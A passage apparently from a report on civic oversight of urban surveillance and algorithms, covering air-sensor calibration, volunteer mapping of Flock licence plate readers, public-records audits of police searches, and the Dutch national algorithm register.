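The camera at Shenango needed little calibration, because its pictures only had to show that smoke left the plant at a certain time. Showing how much pollution people breathed requires more calibration. Hsu and colleagues plotted their sensors' readings on the same chart as the official station's, which allowed a rough comparison, but they describe no step for correcting the readings. A company could reply that cheap sensors read too high.

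That reply would often be right. Many community groups use PurpleAir sensors, which shine a laser through the air and estimate the mass of fine particles from the scattered light. In damp air, particles take up water and scatter more light, so the sensor's reading is too high. Calibrating the sensor means putting it beside a trusted instrument and working out how their readings relate.

Three EPA scientists, Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, compared PurpleAir sensors with government monitors at the same sites. PM2.5 means particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Their correction is

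*corrected PM2.5* = 0.524 × *raw reading* − 0.0862 × *relative humidity* + 5.75,

with particles in micrograms per cubic metre and humidity in per cent.

Suppose a sensor reports a daily average of 50 when the humidity is 50%. Multiplying 50 by 0.524 gives 26.2, and subtracting 4.3 for humidity and adding 5.75 gives about 27.6. A group that presented the raw figure at a hearing would be claiming that the air was well over the US daily standard of 35, when the best estimate is that it was under. If the company's consultant did the calculation first, officials would have reason to doubt the rest of the group's evidence too.

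A corrected reading is harder to dismiss, particularly for the EPA, whose own staff worked out the equation. But Barkjohn and colleagues based the equation on the EPA's 24-hour averages, so it may not suit a ten-minute spike from a coke oven. Industrial particles may also scatter light differently from the mixture at the government sites. A group near a plant should therefore run one of its own sensors beside an official monitor for a few weeks, if the authorities allow it.

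Scientists also revise corrections. *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* extends the national correction to very high concentrations, because the sensors' response may stop being proportional above about 300 micrograms per cubic meter. *Calibration of PurpleAir PA-I and PA-II monitors* (2022) derives a separate calibration from measurements in California, Washington and Oregon. Since two equations can give different answers for the same reading, a group should choose one before looking at the results and keep the raw data so that others can redo the calculation.

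Calibration can't correct for a badly placed sensor. One beside a kitchen vent mostly measures cooking fumes, and a network of volunteers' homes may miss the streets where people have no spare time or reliable internet. Residents' instruments also raise privacy questions. A camera trained on a chimney may record a neighbour's garden, and a smell report with an exact time and place shows that somebody was there. *CleanAirNowKC* mentions an earlier system that sent air-quality information to passing devices without their owners' permission. Surveillance-technology ordinances bind city departments, not residents' groups, so a group has to write its own rules on where sensors go, what a camera may record, how long to keep the pictures and how precisely to publish locations.

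### Mapping plate readers from the street

Licence plate readers are visible to passers-by. The Washington Examiner's *DeFlock started from one man's curiosity* (2026) recounts that Will Freeman, a software engineer, began noticing them on a drive across the United States in 2024 and found that none of his friends knew what they were. That October he started DeFlock, a website where volunteers map the cameras.

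DeFlock stores its data in OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that anyone can edit. In DeFlock's *Why we use OpenStreetMap*, Freeman explains that the map already showed thousands of plate readers and had a community of volunteers who watch for vandalism and undo it. Adding a camera takes little skill. According to *Flock Hunting*, a volunteer drops a point on the map, pastes in a few standard labels and sets the direction the camera faces. Some local groups also hold "Flock Walks" to find cameras and explain what they do.

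The map listed more than 76,000 plate readers by February 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026), and it can show residents much more than their council's contracts do. In Denton, Texas, the police have a contract for 10 Flock cameras (Cardona, 2026, *Majority of Dallas City Council indicates support for keeping Flock cameras*), but local activists estimate that the city has 61 (KERA News' *A look at Flock police cameras in Denton*, 2026). The estimate does not include who runs the other 51. KUT News' *Austin-area cities are abandoning their Flock cameras* (2026) reports that elsewhere in Texas, shopping centres, homeowners' associations, large shops and the state police have their own cameras. A council that debates only the cameras it contracts for may therefore overlook most of the surveillance in its city.

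The count is incomplete, though. The Texas Observer later cited the map's figure of nearly 92,000 readers, while the Washington Examiner put Flock's total above 120,000 in August 2026. Even if every reader on the map were Flock's, about a quarter of the company's cameras would be missing, and the map also includes other makers' cameras. A street may show no cameras on the map only because no volunteer has checked it.

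Volunteers also can't always identify the cameras they find. In the post *Flock Cameras and Other ALPRS* (Ralphia, 2026), a mapper in San Bernardino, California, asks for help identifying who made and owns some squat cameras. The cameras on DeFlock's map stand beside public roads, and residents can hardly debate them without knowing where they are. Police may still object that the map helps criminals, and DeFlock does invite drivers to use it to avoid cameras.

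### What Washington's search logs revealed

A map can't show who searches the pictures. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, partly answered that question using public records laws, which let anyone ask a government agency for its documents. In July 2025 the researchers sent requests to 48 law-enforcement agencies in Washington state known to use Flock. They asked each agency for a log of searches by its own staff, a log of outsiders' searches of its cameras, and the list of organisations with which it shared data. They had reviewed records from 35 jurisdictions when they published.

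The researchers then compared the logs with the sharing lists. If Border Patrol, a federal immigration agency, had searched a city's cameras but did not appear on the city's list, it had got in without the city's explicit permission. They found three routes:

| Route | How the records reveal it | Finding for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Front door" | The agency's sharing list includes Border Patrol | At least eight local agencies |
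| "Back door" | Border Patrol appears in the log of outside searches but not on the sharing list | At least ten police departments |
| "Side door" | An officer searches for another agency and enters a reason such as "ICE" | One Washington sheriff's office, and thousands of searches by agencies in other states |

State law restricts local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement, so any of the three could be unlawful. The side-door figure includes only officers who typed a revealing reason. Many others entered "investigation" or something equally vague, so nobody can tell from the log what they were doing.

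The study could not establish how Border Patrol gained back-door access to the cameras. Flock's "National Lookup" setting, which an agency turns on by ticking one box, lets agencies across the country search that agency's cameras. The records did not show whether any department had turned it on. Some may have done so without understanding it, or Flock may have given Border Patrol access regardless of the setting. In August 2025, Flock's chief executive had admitted that the company "inadvertently provided inaccurate information" about its dealings with federal agencies.

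It is also hard to tell from the records what would have protected a city. The researchers found three agencies with no sign of back-door or side-door searches and suggested that all three had given access only to agencies in Washington. But the study's appendix shows out-of-state organisations on the sharing list of one of them, Kittitas County. Border Patrol also searched Renton's cameras, even though Renton's list contained only Washington agencies.

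In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock Safety complained that the researchers had not contacted it and said their report contained many errors. It also said that every customer has complete control over sharing and that it had removed federal agencies from its national and state-wide searches months earlier. The statement does not address the ten departments whose logs contain searches they had not explicitly authorised.

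Officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood did not know about Border Patrol's searches until the researchers told them, and all three police departments changed their programmes within days, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. The study probably led to those changes, since nothing else had brought the searches to the departments' attention.

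Lynnwood's police chief had meant to give access only to Washington agencies that had signed an agreement, but the National Lookup setting was on for nine days, during which out-of-state agencies made more than 100,000 searches. At least 16 directly concerned immigration enforcement. The chief found the setting and turned it off, then paused the whole programme after the university's report revealed the extent of the searches. Residents used the report to press for cancellation, and in February 2026 the council voted 7 to 0 to end the contract (The Daily Herald, *Lynnwood becomes one of the 1st in the state to terminate Flock*, 2026). The mayor had asked members to wait for a state bill on plate readers, and the chief was willing to switch the cameras back on if it passed. The study led to the pause, but the cancellation also depended on months of campaigning and the council's loss of trust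 in the company.

### One resident's request in Pflugerville

Sam Aly, a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, obtained the city's records in 2026 under the state's Public Information Act. Between 16 February and 15 August, 459 outside agencies made 1,597,918 searches that included Pflugerville's cameras, or about one every ten seconds. The city's own police made 5,078 (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*).

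The 1.6 million searches include nationwide ones, which cover thousands of camera networks at once and count as searches of Pflugerville's cameras even if the officer is looking for a car in Georgia. The Texas Tribune found the same pattern when it analysed about 615,000 searches of the Texas state police's network in June. Of those, 48% came from outside the state, and tens of thousands were part of nationwide searches by agencies in Florida and Georgia. Flock's logs also record what an officer asked for, not what the system found. The total therefore doesn't show how many Pflugerville drivers police looked for, only that hundreds of agencies could have found one.

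The number of agencies was more damaging, because the city had assured residents that nationwide sharing was off. The city said it had authorised only 83 agencies, so at least 376 of the 459 had searched without authorisation. Council member Jonathan Coffman said staff had checked the configuration and found it correctly set to block statewide and national sharing, but he wrote that the system "appears to be doing something else", as quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*.

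A city spokesperson said Flock had recently disclosed a bug that let Pflugerville's records appear in national searches. The monthly dashboard reports Flock had been sending the police included only searches by their own officers and authorised agencies (Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies*), so anyone who relied on them would have concluded that the safeguards were working.

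The city's contract had expired on 31 July, but the cameras kept running while officials negotiated a two-year extension. After the discovery, the city manager had staff turn the system off and cover the cameras. On 25 August the council voted unanimously not to renew the lease, which would have cost $87,500 a year, according to Community Impact's *Pflugerville City Council votes to end Flock Safety contract*.

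The council might have refused the extension even without Aly's records. More than 150 people sent letters asking it to end the contract. One campaign page, Ground Game Texas' *Tell Pflugerville City Council*, made a general case about privacy, and other Texas cities were dropping Flock that summer. But general opposition doesn't explain why the city covered the cameras before the vote, or why the police chief, Willie Richards, had lost confidence in the company's ability to protect the city's data while still calling plate readers valuable.

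In nearby Kyle, similar evidence had little effect. Outside agencies searched the city's data more than 1.5 million times in under three months, about twice the rate in Pflugerville, but the council voted 6 to 1 against ending its contracts for 47 cameras and two drones (Bitonel, 2026, *Kyle voters could decide future of Flock cameras*). Round Rock's police shared data with 1,453 agencies, more than half of them outside Texas, and their chief told KUT News that the cameras would stay unless the council decided otherwise. One likely reason for the difference is that Pflugerville's log contradicted what the city had promised, whereas evidence of wide sharing does not embarrass a department that chose to share widely.

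Pflugerville's council passed a resolution to adopt standards for secure, accountable, fair and explainable (SAFE) technology on the night it dropped Flock, according to Govly's meeting summary, *City Council 8-25-26* (2026). The city said its SAFE policy would protect city data, combine the technology's outputs with accountable human judgment, and require transparency and council approval for high-risk systems such as plate readers. In October the council passed the SAFE Act to tighten oversight of AI, surveillance tools and data sharing (Leh, 2026, *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*).

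Aly's request probably hastened the act, a reform that some residents already wanted. In May, three months before the records emerged, a group reviewing the city charter recommended a technology and surveillance oversight board, according to Citizen Portal's *Charter reviewers recommend a technology and surveillance oversight board* (2026), an AI-written account of the meeting.

### What outsiders can't measure

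Pittsburgh residents could measure smoke from the coke works without the operator's help. With AI in public spaces, outsiders can see the equipment but not what happens to the data.

| Question | What outsiders can observe | What they need from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the cameras? | Most roadside cameras | The owner of each unmarked camera |
| Who searches the data, and why? | Nothing | Logs with the agency, time and stated reason |
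| How often does the software misread a plate? | The true plates of passing cars | What the software read for the same cars |
| How often do police stop the wrong car? | A few stops that witnesses film or report | Records of alerts, checks and stops |

The comparison with air monitoring fails on the third question. The owner of a PurpleAir sensor can calibrate it against a government monitor because both readings are available. A volunteer with a video camera could record which plates passed a reader, but couldn't calculate an error rate without the reader's output, which the operator holds. Outsiders can't freely inspect the equipment either. The University of Washington researchers note that Flock, unlike all its major competitors, has refused to let independent security analysts test its devices.

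Logs are weaker evidence than a resident's own sensor, because the company under suspicion produces them. In Pflugerville, Flock's dashboard and its log did not match. Comparing several cities' logs helps a little. In May 2025 a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches with the reason "ICE", and the search also appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies. A record deleted from one city's log could therefore survive in another's, though a fault in Flock's software could affect them all.

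Residents also depend on officials to hand the logs over. Five Washington cities refused to release their logs of outside searches, arguing that the logs were not public records because city staff had never looked at them. Sedro-Woolley said it had never run the reports, so no records existed. If courts accept this reasoning, a police department can keep its log secret by never checking it. ABC13's *Conroe residents say city is stonewalling their requests for information* covers a dispute in Texas over requests about the city's Flock cameras. A city's own auditor can usually demand the logs directly, but residents may have to appeal or sue.

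Releasing Flock's logs in full could identify suspects, witnesses or a woman hiding from a violent partner, because the logs include the plate numbers that officers searched for. The images are even more sensitive. If the public could request them, a stalker could find out where a car had been. Stanwood, Washington, put its cameras on hold over whether such requests would be allowed. A city can release the agency, time and stated reason for each search while masking the plate, but masking makes it harder to spot an officer who repeatedly looks up the same person. Replacing each plate with a consistent code would keep such patterns visible.

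A city's power to open a system to outside testing is greatest before it signs the contract. It could require the company to provide complete logs in a form the city can publish, and to let an independent tester compare the software's readings with film of the same traffic. The test would have to be fairly large, because if the software misreads one plate in a thousand, a sample of 300 cars will probably contain no errors. An average license plate reader in Oakland makes about 6,000 reads a day, so filming beside one for two days should turn up about a dozen errors. The tester would then need to delete the film, because it would also record where thousands of people drove.

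## Publishing a register of algorithms

Pflugerville's search log became public because a resident asked for it. A government with an algorithm register doesn't wait for a request. It publishes a catalogue of its algorithms that gives each one's purpose, data and safeguards, so residents can find systems they hadn't heard of. American surveillance ordinances often produce inventories too, but a register also covers software that doesn't watch anyone, such as the traffic-signal system that fell outside Seattle's surveillance law.

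### From two cities to a national register

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first municipal registers in September 2020, each with a handful of systems. Amsterdam started with a parking enforcement system, a tool for sorting residents' reports about problems in the street, and a model for finding illegal holiday lets. Helsinki's first entries were mostly chatbots. *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (Digital Government, 2026), an article on a Dutch government news site, dates both registers to 2019, a year before the public could use them.

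The Dutch national register followed a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Parliament then passed two motions, one asking for a register and one asking the government to make it mandatory, according to the interior ministry's letter *Stand van zaken Algoritmeregister* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022). The register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations, but registration was voluntary and still is. Amsterdam merged its own register into the national one at the start of 2025, which reduced the city's costs.

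By 5 June 2026, 513 organisations had joined the Algorithm Register and it held 1,450 descriptions, 40% more than in July 2025, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). The interior ministry is aiming for 1,600 descriptions by the end of 2026.

### How to build a register

The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch justice ministry, describes how organisations first list all their algorithms, then decide which belong in the register, write the descriptions, check them and publish.

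Staff easily overlook software they bought rather than built. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (Gemeente.nu, October 2026) reports on a study by the Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's audit service. Five of the ten national organisations the study examined had no process for registering purchased algorithms, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. This matters a great deal for cities, which buy much of their street equipment. The purchasing department could ask about algorithms before signing each contract, and the contract could require the supplier to provide the technical details. Amsterdam has published model contract clauses on algorithms that other municipalities can use.

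Someone must then decide which algorithms are important enough to publish. The Dutch health ministry (VWS) sorts its algorithms into four categories from the government's guidance: high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, systems that affect the people concerned, systems worth publishing for other reasons (such as demystifying AI), and exempt systems. The justice ministry treats publication as compulsory for the first two.

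Similar systems can end up in different categories. Amsterdam classes its pedestrian counters as "impactful" and lists a privacy assessment. Rotterdam's entry, *Crowd monitoring* in the Algorithm Register, is under "other" and has no impact assessment. The two systems may collect different data, so both labels could be right. But "other" also includes a pilot that uses sound sensors to recognise types of noise and spot incidents in public spaces earlier. Its entry notes that the impact is low. The impact of a street microphone depends on what it records and who responds to it, and residents may disagree with the officials who filled in the form.

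Each entry also needs an owner. Amsterdam's entries give a shared email address for questions about algorithms. One organisation in the audit made someone responsible for each algorithm instead of assigning responsibility only at organisation level. The auditors found that this took more work but brought accountability closer to the people who use the system.

Entries go out of date if nobody has a reason to reopen them. The Algorithm Register's *Public Eye* entry describes an earlier Amsterdam crowd counter that the city stopped using in 2021. Staff last changed it in September 2025, yet most of it is still in the present tense, including plans to expand the system. A city could avoid this by requiring an update whenever it signs a new contract, installs a major software release or retires a system.

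Finally, readers of a register need somewhere to complain. The City of Amsterdam (2021) invited readers of its original register to help build the city's algorithms by giving feedback. An email address is enough to collect feedback, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer. Challenging the use of an algorithm in court is harder. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, explain that Dutch administrative courts review individual decisions, such as a fine or a refused benefit, and that a government's choice to use an algorithm does not count as one. A resident who objects to a counting camera itself must therefore go to the civil courts.

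### An entry on counting pedestrians

Amsterdam uses cameras to count pedestrians and cyclists at busy places. The Algorithm Register's entry for the system, *Slow traffic monitoring system Amsterdam*, is one of the better ones for a system in public space, but it omits a lot.

| Question | What the entry provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Why are the cameras there? | Safety, the flow of people at busy places, and pedestrians' comfort | Whether the system has improved any of these |
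| What do they record? | Numbers in each direction, speed, density and type of traffic; the sensor itself turns images into counts | How long the sensor holds an image |
| Who acts on the counts? | Software can change information signs every minute; staff decide on larger measures, such as one-way walking routes, after checking the location | How often either happens |
| How accurate are they? | Staff regularly compare the counts with the real numbers on the street | The results |
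| Who made the system? | The city, "for own calculation rules" | Who made the cameras and the software that recognises people |
| What could go wrong? | Wrong counts; in theory, somebody could follow a lone passer-by from sensor to sensor by combining datasets | What the city does to prevent this |

The entry also cites the Road Traffic Act as the system's legal basis and links to the published counts, the city's privacy assessment and a map of the sensors. Residents willing to read through these may find some of the answers missing from the entry. The entry is still useful to most people because from it they learn that the camera overhead counts people and that the city stores no personal data from it, though they have to trust the city on the second point.

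The two most important omissions are the supplier and the error rate. A resident who knew the supplier could look up how its cameras had performed elsewhere. Without an error rate, nobody outside the city government can judge whether the city should change signs automatically based on these counts.

According to the *Public Eye* entry, the software needed to be about 70% accurate to be useful for managing traffic and was about 90% accurate in practice. But the city calculated the second figure from the training images, and software usually does better on images it has learned from than on new ones, so the figure is probably too high. Readers can see this problem only because the entry explains where the figure came from.

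Residents can also learn from comparing entries. Amsterdam justifies its counting cameras as "the only way" to count effectively, since one camera can monitor a large area. Another entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register describes a trial in the same city of a radar sensor that counts people without taking pictures, as a more private alternative to cameras. The radar may cover too little ground, but a resident who reads both entries can ask the city how the trial went.

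Some entries are surprisingly frank. In its entry for the crowd-information service, Amsterdam admits that it has not independently verified that data from the supplier Resono is fully anonymous, and cites a certificate instead. It also warns that pickpockets could use the service to find crowds.

Other entries contain very little. The Algorithm Register's entry *Shape recognition public space* covers software that Amsterdam uses for surveillance and enforcement. Six of its fields, including those for risks, legal basis and data, contain the same sentence referring the reader to other entries.

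### Why a count of entries does not measure coverage

In July 2025 the Dutch justice and asylum ministries and their agencies had 32 algorithms in the register. They had also identified 32 that they were supposed to publish, but only 14 of those were in the register. The other 18 entries were voluntary and mattered less than the 18 required ones that were still missing. The ministries planned to publish the missing ones by the end of the year.

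In the whole register, 757 entries, more than half, are in the "other" category, and only 41 describe high-risk AI. An entry does not always describe a single working system. *Public Eye* still has an entry five years after the cameras stopped, and the entry on shape recognition gives an overview of systems that have their own entries. Cities that buy the same translation software may each register it.

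The number of entries varies so much between municipalities that it probably reflects how diligently they register algorithms more than how many they use. Of 342 municipalities, 194 had at least one entry in June 2026. Another 90 had joined but had no entries, including Maastricht and Zwolle, and 58 had not joined. Among the ten largest cities, Amsterdam had 69 entries and Breda had 2. Asten, with less than a tenth of Breda's population, had 13.

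Measuring a register's coverage requires a count of the systems that exist. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) tried to count those in central government for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). It asked 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems, and only 5% of those were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The 5% figure somewhat understates coverage, since 167 of the systems were experiments and not every system has to be registered. But Verboeket and van den Brink note that only 120 were in regular use. Even if all the registered systems were among those 120, the register would have covered at most about one in five of them.

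The 5% figure is now two years old, and the register has grown a lot since, but important systems are still missing. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the Dutch benefits agency was using an unregistered algorithm to find parents who might have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency uses it to offer them help, and more than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. But the Court of Audit had warned in 2025 that staff who investigate abuse could read the notes from these conversations with parents. The omission is awkward, since the register exists largely because of a scandal over childcare benefits.

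### Tests of quality

Many of the first entries in the Dutch register were incomplete. Janssen (2023), in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden, found that 55% of all fields were empty. The same year, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that only some of the 123 entries were complete.

Janssen also checked whether certain fields were correct, and only 9% of web addresses and 10% of dates passed. The main problem with web addresses was that few organisations had entered one. The field was empty in 89% of entries, so at most 11% could have passed. Most of the addresses that were entered seem to have been correct.

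By 2026 the register had different weaknesses. The Auditdienst Rijk examined 37 entries from the ten national organisations and found that the administrative fields were almost always in order, but the fields explaining the system mostly fell short of the register's own standard. Under "considerations", where organisations should weigh advantages against disadvantages, they listed almost only advantages, much as Amsterdam did for its counting cameras. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow about a third of the entries. The sample was small and included no municipalities, but cities use the same form.

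An empty field is hard to interpret, because the organisation may never have assessed the system or may have assessed it without publishing the result. People who tried the register in 2023 noticed that some assessments they knew about were missing from the entries. They suggested standard answers such as "not done", "not needed" and "in progress", which would take almost no effort and make omissions visible.

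The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for their documents on how they manage algorithms for its report *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*. Only Nijmegen delivered them within the legal limit of four weeks. Amsterdam, Utrecht and Groningen delivered theirs later. Nijmegen had just 4 entries in the national register in 2026, so a short list doesn't necessarily mean that a city is secretive.

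Bits of Freedom also found that cities often used their most complex and invasive algorithms on vulnerable people, such as welfare recipients and residents of supposed problem neighbourhoods. The finding is based on documents from four cities, and the group campaigns on the subject. The missed deadlines are harder to dispute, and a city that can't find its own paperwork in four weeks is unlikely to have complete register entries.

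### The dispute over what registers are worth

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the first two registers and argued that there was much to learn from cities that treated AI as a public service open to inspection. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that this approach makes government AI look normal while leaving out the politics, and warned of "ethics theater".

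A register informs residents about a system but gives no one the power to refuse it. Under a surveillance ordinance, a city publishes its documents so that a council can vote on them, whereas a Dutch city can add a system to the register years after switching it on, without a vote. The register has a status for systems in development, which Amsterdam used for its radar counter, so a city could publish early and ask for comments. It would need a separate rule to make anyone act on them. Dutch officials more or less accept this. The head of AI policy at the interior ministry told Digital Government that registration is only a starting point and that the real work is discussing the risks and whether to stop using some systems.

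Cath and Jansen also noted how few systems the registers covered. A city can list its chatbots while more dangerous systems, such as those the police use, go unlisted. Dutch police belong to a national force, so Amsterdam's own register was never likely to cover their systems. The national register has narrowed this gap, with six police entries by July 2025. But the justice ministry allows exceptions when publication would harm investigations, and organisations keep internal records of the systems they withhold. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a description of how detectives select suspects could help the suspects. Publishing the number of withheld systems would reveal nothing sensitive and would allow parliament to ask about them.

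Amsterdam's failed welfare model, Smart Check, supports Floridi's side. The city had published its claims for the model in the register before the pilot contradicted them. The entry is still there, marked "out of use", and lists three impact assessments. Other governments considering a similar model can learn from this one, which would be much harder if the city had tested it in private.

This suggests that both sides are partly right. A register is useful because it lets people check official claims, but somebody else has to do the checking, and another body needs the power to stop the system.

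### Should registration be compulsory?

Bits of Freedom wants the law to require registration of high-impact algorithms. The case for this is fairly strong. While registration is voluntary, residents cannot tell from a missing entry whether the city doesn't use such a system or hasn't listed it. Verboeket and van den Brink make the same point about the national figures. Voluntary registration also makes it easy for the least careful organisations to opt out. Janssen expected a legal duty within a year or two of 2023, but there is still none.

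The main burden is staff time. The justice and asylum ministries, which oversee more than 40 organisations, told parliament in a letter that listing and documenting everything properly takes considerable effort. A project group helps them write in plain Dutch. A village council has no such help, but municipalities that use the same product could share one description and add only their own locations and settings.

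A duty to register could also encourage organisations to play down their systems. The Court of Audit saw an incentive to classify AI as low risk, and that incentive would grow if only high-impact systems had to be registered. One remedy is to publish the decisions to leave systems out, as Seattle does under its surveillance ordinance.

Britain's experience shows that a duty to publish needs enforcement. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public bodies, and in February 2024 the government said central departments would have to use it. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to a report by parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The template is better than the Dutch one in some respects, since it has fields for the supplier, the method of purchase, the senior official responsible and how well the model performs. Most of these are missing from Amsterdam's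 entry on pedestrian counting. But the duty does not extend to local councils, which run many of Britain's street cameras.

It is harder for a law to make organisations give informative answers than to make them fill in a form. The Dutch auditors found that organisations already get the simple fields right. A legal duty would therefore work best if a sample of entries were checked regularly and organisations had to explain any field they left blank. Part of the duty will come from the European Union, which is setting up a database of high-risk systems.

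### Signs beside sensors and the people who read them

People who see a camera and wonder about it are unlikely to start by searching a national website, but they might read a sign on the spot. With *Public Eye*, Amsterdam put a sticker with a unique code on each camera. Passers-by could look up the code on a city map to find out what the camera was for. Digital Trust for Places and Routines, an open standard that began at Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs, uses icons for a sensor's purpose and data, with a QR code for the details. Such signs have room for very little information, so they work best as a way into a register.

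Amsterdam's sensor register also covers equipment the city doesn't own. According to openresearch.amsterdam, since December 2021 anyone who installs a data-collecting sensor in the city's public space for professional purposes has had to report it, and residents can look up the reported sensors. In Denton, by contrast, activists had to count the license plate readers themselves and still didn't know who ran most of them.

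There is little evidence that residents use algorithm registers. The Dutch national register's dashboard counts organisations and entries but not readers. The most detailed study of its users is *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) by ICTU, a public body that carries out digital projects for the Dutch government. Its researcher interviewed 43 people, only four of them ordinary citizens; the others were regulators, academics, campaigners, companies, officials and journalists. Most interviewees found the site clear and reliable. But the researcher had invited them and asked them to click through it, so the study doesn't show whether people would visit the register on their own.

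Many interviewees couldn't find the full list of algorithms without the researcher's help. A search for "parkeren", the Dutch for "to park", found nothing, while "parkeer" worked. They pointed out that someone with a problem usually knows which organisation caused it but not what the algorithm is called. Some wanted to search by postcode, which would suit street cameras particularly well.

The more technical interviewees valued being able to download the whole register as a spreadsheet. Janssen tested the register that way. A local journalist or council member could use the same file to see which of a city's systems have no impact assessment listed. A register that few residents open can still be useful if people like these read it and raise what they find in public.

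## Checking use and data sharing after approval

Residents can learn from a register entry that police use plate readers to find stolen cars, but not that an officer used one last night to look for a former partner. Catching such misuse requires somebody to record each use of the system, compare the records with the rules and act on the results.

### Access logs and search reasons

A useful access log for a plate reader lists the officer, agency, time, plate or vehicle description, and reason for each search. A city needs these details for outside agencies' searches as well as its own. It also needs a record of changes to the system's settings, which few people think to request until they discover that a setting is wrong.

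The stated reason is the most important part of the entry, because the rest looks the same whether an officer is investigating a burglary or tracking a girlfriend. But officers often fail to give a clear reason. The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) reports that CalMatters examined 491,000 searches of Riverside County's plate data from about a month in 2025 and found vague reasons for more than 64,000, or 13%. Austin Chronicle's *Emails reveal improper use by APD of license plate reader program* reports that one search in five had no clearly documented reason at several points during a pilot in Austin. A police unit audited the pilot every quarter, and the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* concluded that this unit generally ensured compliance, despite some missing or late data. So a programme can pass regular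 audits even when officers don't clearly explain many of their searches.

Software can require officers to give a more useful reason for a search. In an email to California police departments, Flock Safety (2026) wrote that since December 2025 officers have had to choose a type of offence from a menu before searching. A filter added in July 2025 blocks searches in California if the stated reason mentions immigration or reproductive healthcare. The menu should end blank entries, but the filter only stops officers who state a forbidden purpose. An officer who enters "vehicle theft" instead still gets results.

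### Atlanta's audit of 115,578 searches

By September 2026, dozens of police officers in Georgia had lost their jobs or been arrested over alleged misuse of plate readers. Allegations had mounted after Flock released an auditing tool (Croft, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*, 2026). The tool flags searches that differ from an agency's typical use (Augusta CEO, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance*, 2026). In August, Atlanta's mayor ordered a review, and the police assembled a team to look for unauthorised searches (Abusaid, *Amid growing scrutiny, Atlanta police look to root out Flock misuse*, 2026).

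*Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that the team flagged 79 of 115,578 searches, or about 7 in 10,000. A flag is only a reason to look further. Forty searches for one plate could be part of stalking or a murder investigation, and only the case file will show which. In McDonough, a smaller Georgia city, Flock's system flagged 32 searches in seven months, and the police department concluded that all 32 had followed its policy (WSB-TV).

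Atlanta's police chief said in September that he expected to finish investigating the 79 searches within 60 days. In mid-November the investigation was still open, and 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) again gave a 60-day estimate.

The same report classified 99.93% of the searches as within policy, but that is only the share the team did not flag. To confirm it, the team would have had to compare the other 115,499 searches with case files. At five minutes each, that would take 60 people a month, which is about how long the whole audit took.

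A false reason for a search is the main thing such an audit can miss. Suppose an officer wants to know where a former partner spends the evenings. The officer searches for the partner's plate, chooses "vehicle theft" and types the number of a real theft case. The log entry shows an authorised user, a valid offence and a genuine case number, so nothing looks wrong. To catch this, an auditor would have to open the case file and notice that the plate is unrelated to the case or that the officer never worked on it.

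Repeated searches can reveal an officer's misuse even when the reason given for each one looks fine. In Florida, police arrested a Pinellas County deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. Reporters, not the sheriff's office, had noticed the pattern in the audit data, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). But software that looks for departures from an agency's typical use will probably miss a bad habit that most of its officers share, such as writing "investigation" as the reason for a search.

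Automatic flags therefore work best alongside a random sample that auditors check against case files. If 1% of Atlanta's searches, or more than 1,100, had false reasons, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 7 in 10,000 had false reasons, the chance would be less than 20%. A clean sample of 300 is good evidence against widespread abuse but weak evidence that no officer is stalking anyone. Berkeley's policy for live private video already calls for this kind of sampling.

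It also matters who does the checking. In 2025 Atlanta's police said they had not helped any federal agency with immigration enforcement that year. Journalists then checked the search records and found that investigators had searched for migrants at least 15 times (Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025)). After the 2026 audit the department began monthly audits and required outside agencies to send their requests through authorised Atlanta officers. With the second change, a local officer can account for every outside request, provided that the officer asks what it is for.

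### Annual reports and San Francisco's audit

Most surveillance ordinances require departments to summarise their use of the technology in a regular report, because few council members will read a search log. The San Francisco Controller's Office tested 12 of these reports in its October 2025 audit. All had arrived on time, but some contained almost no information. In its report on drones, the fire department stated only that staff had used the technology "according to policy". The police report on gunshot detection gave the number of alerts but not how many were correct.

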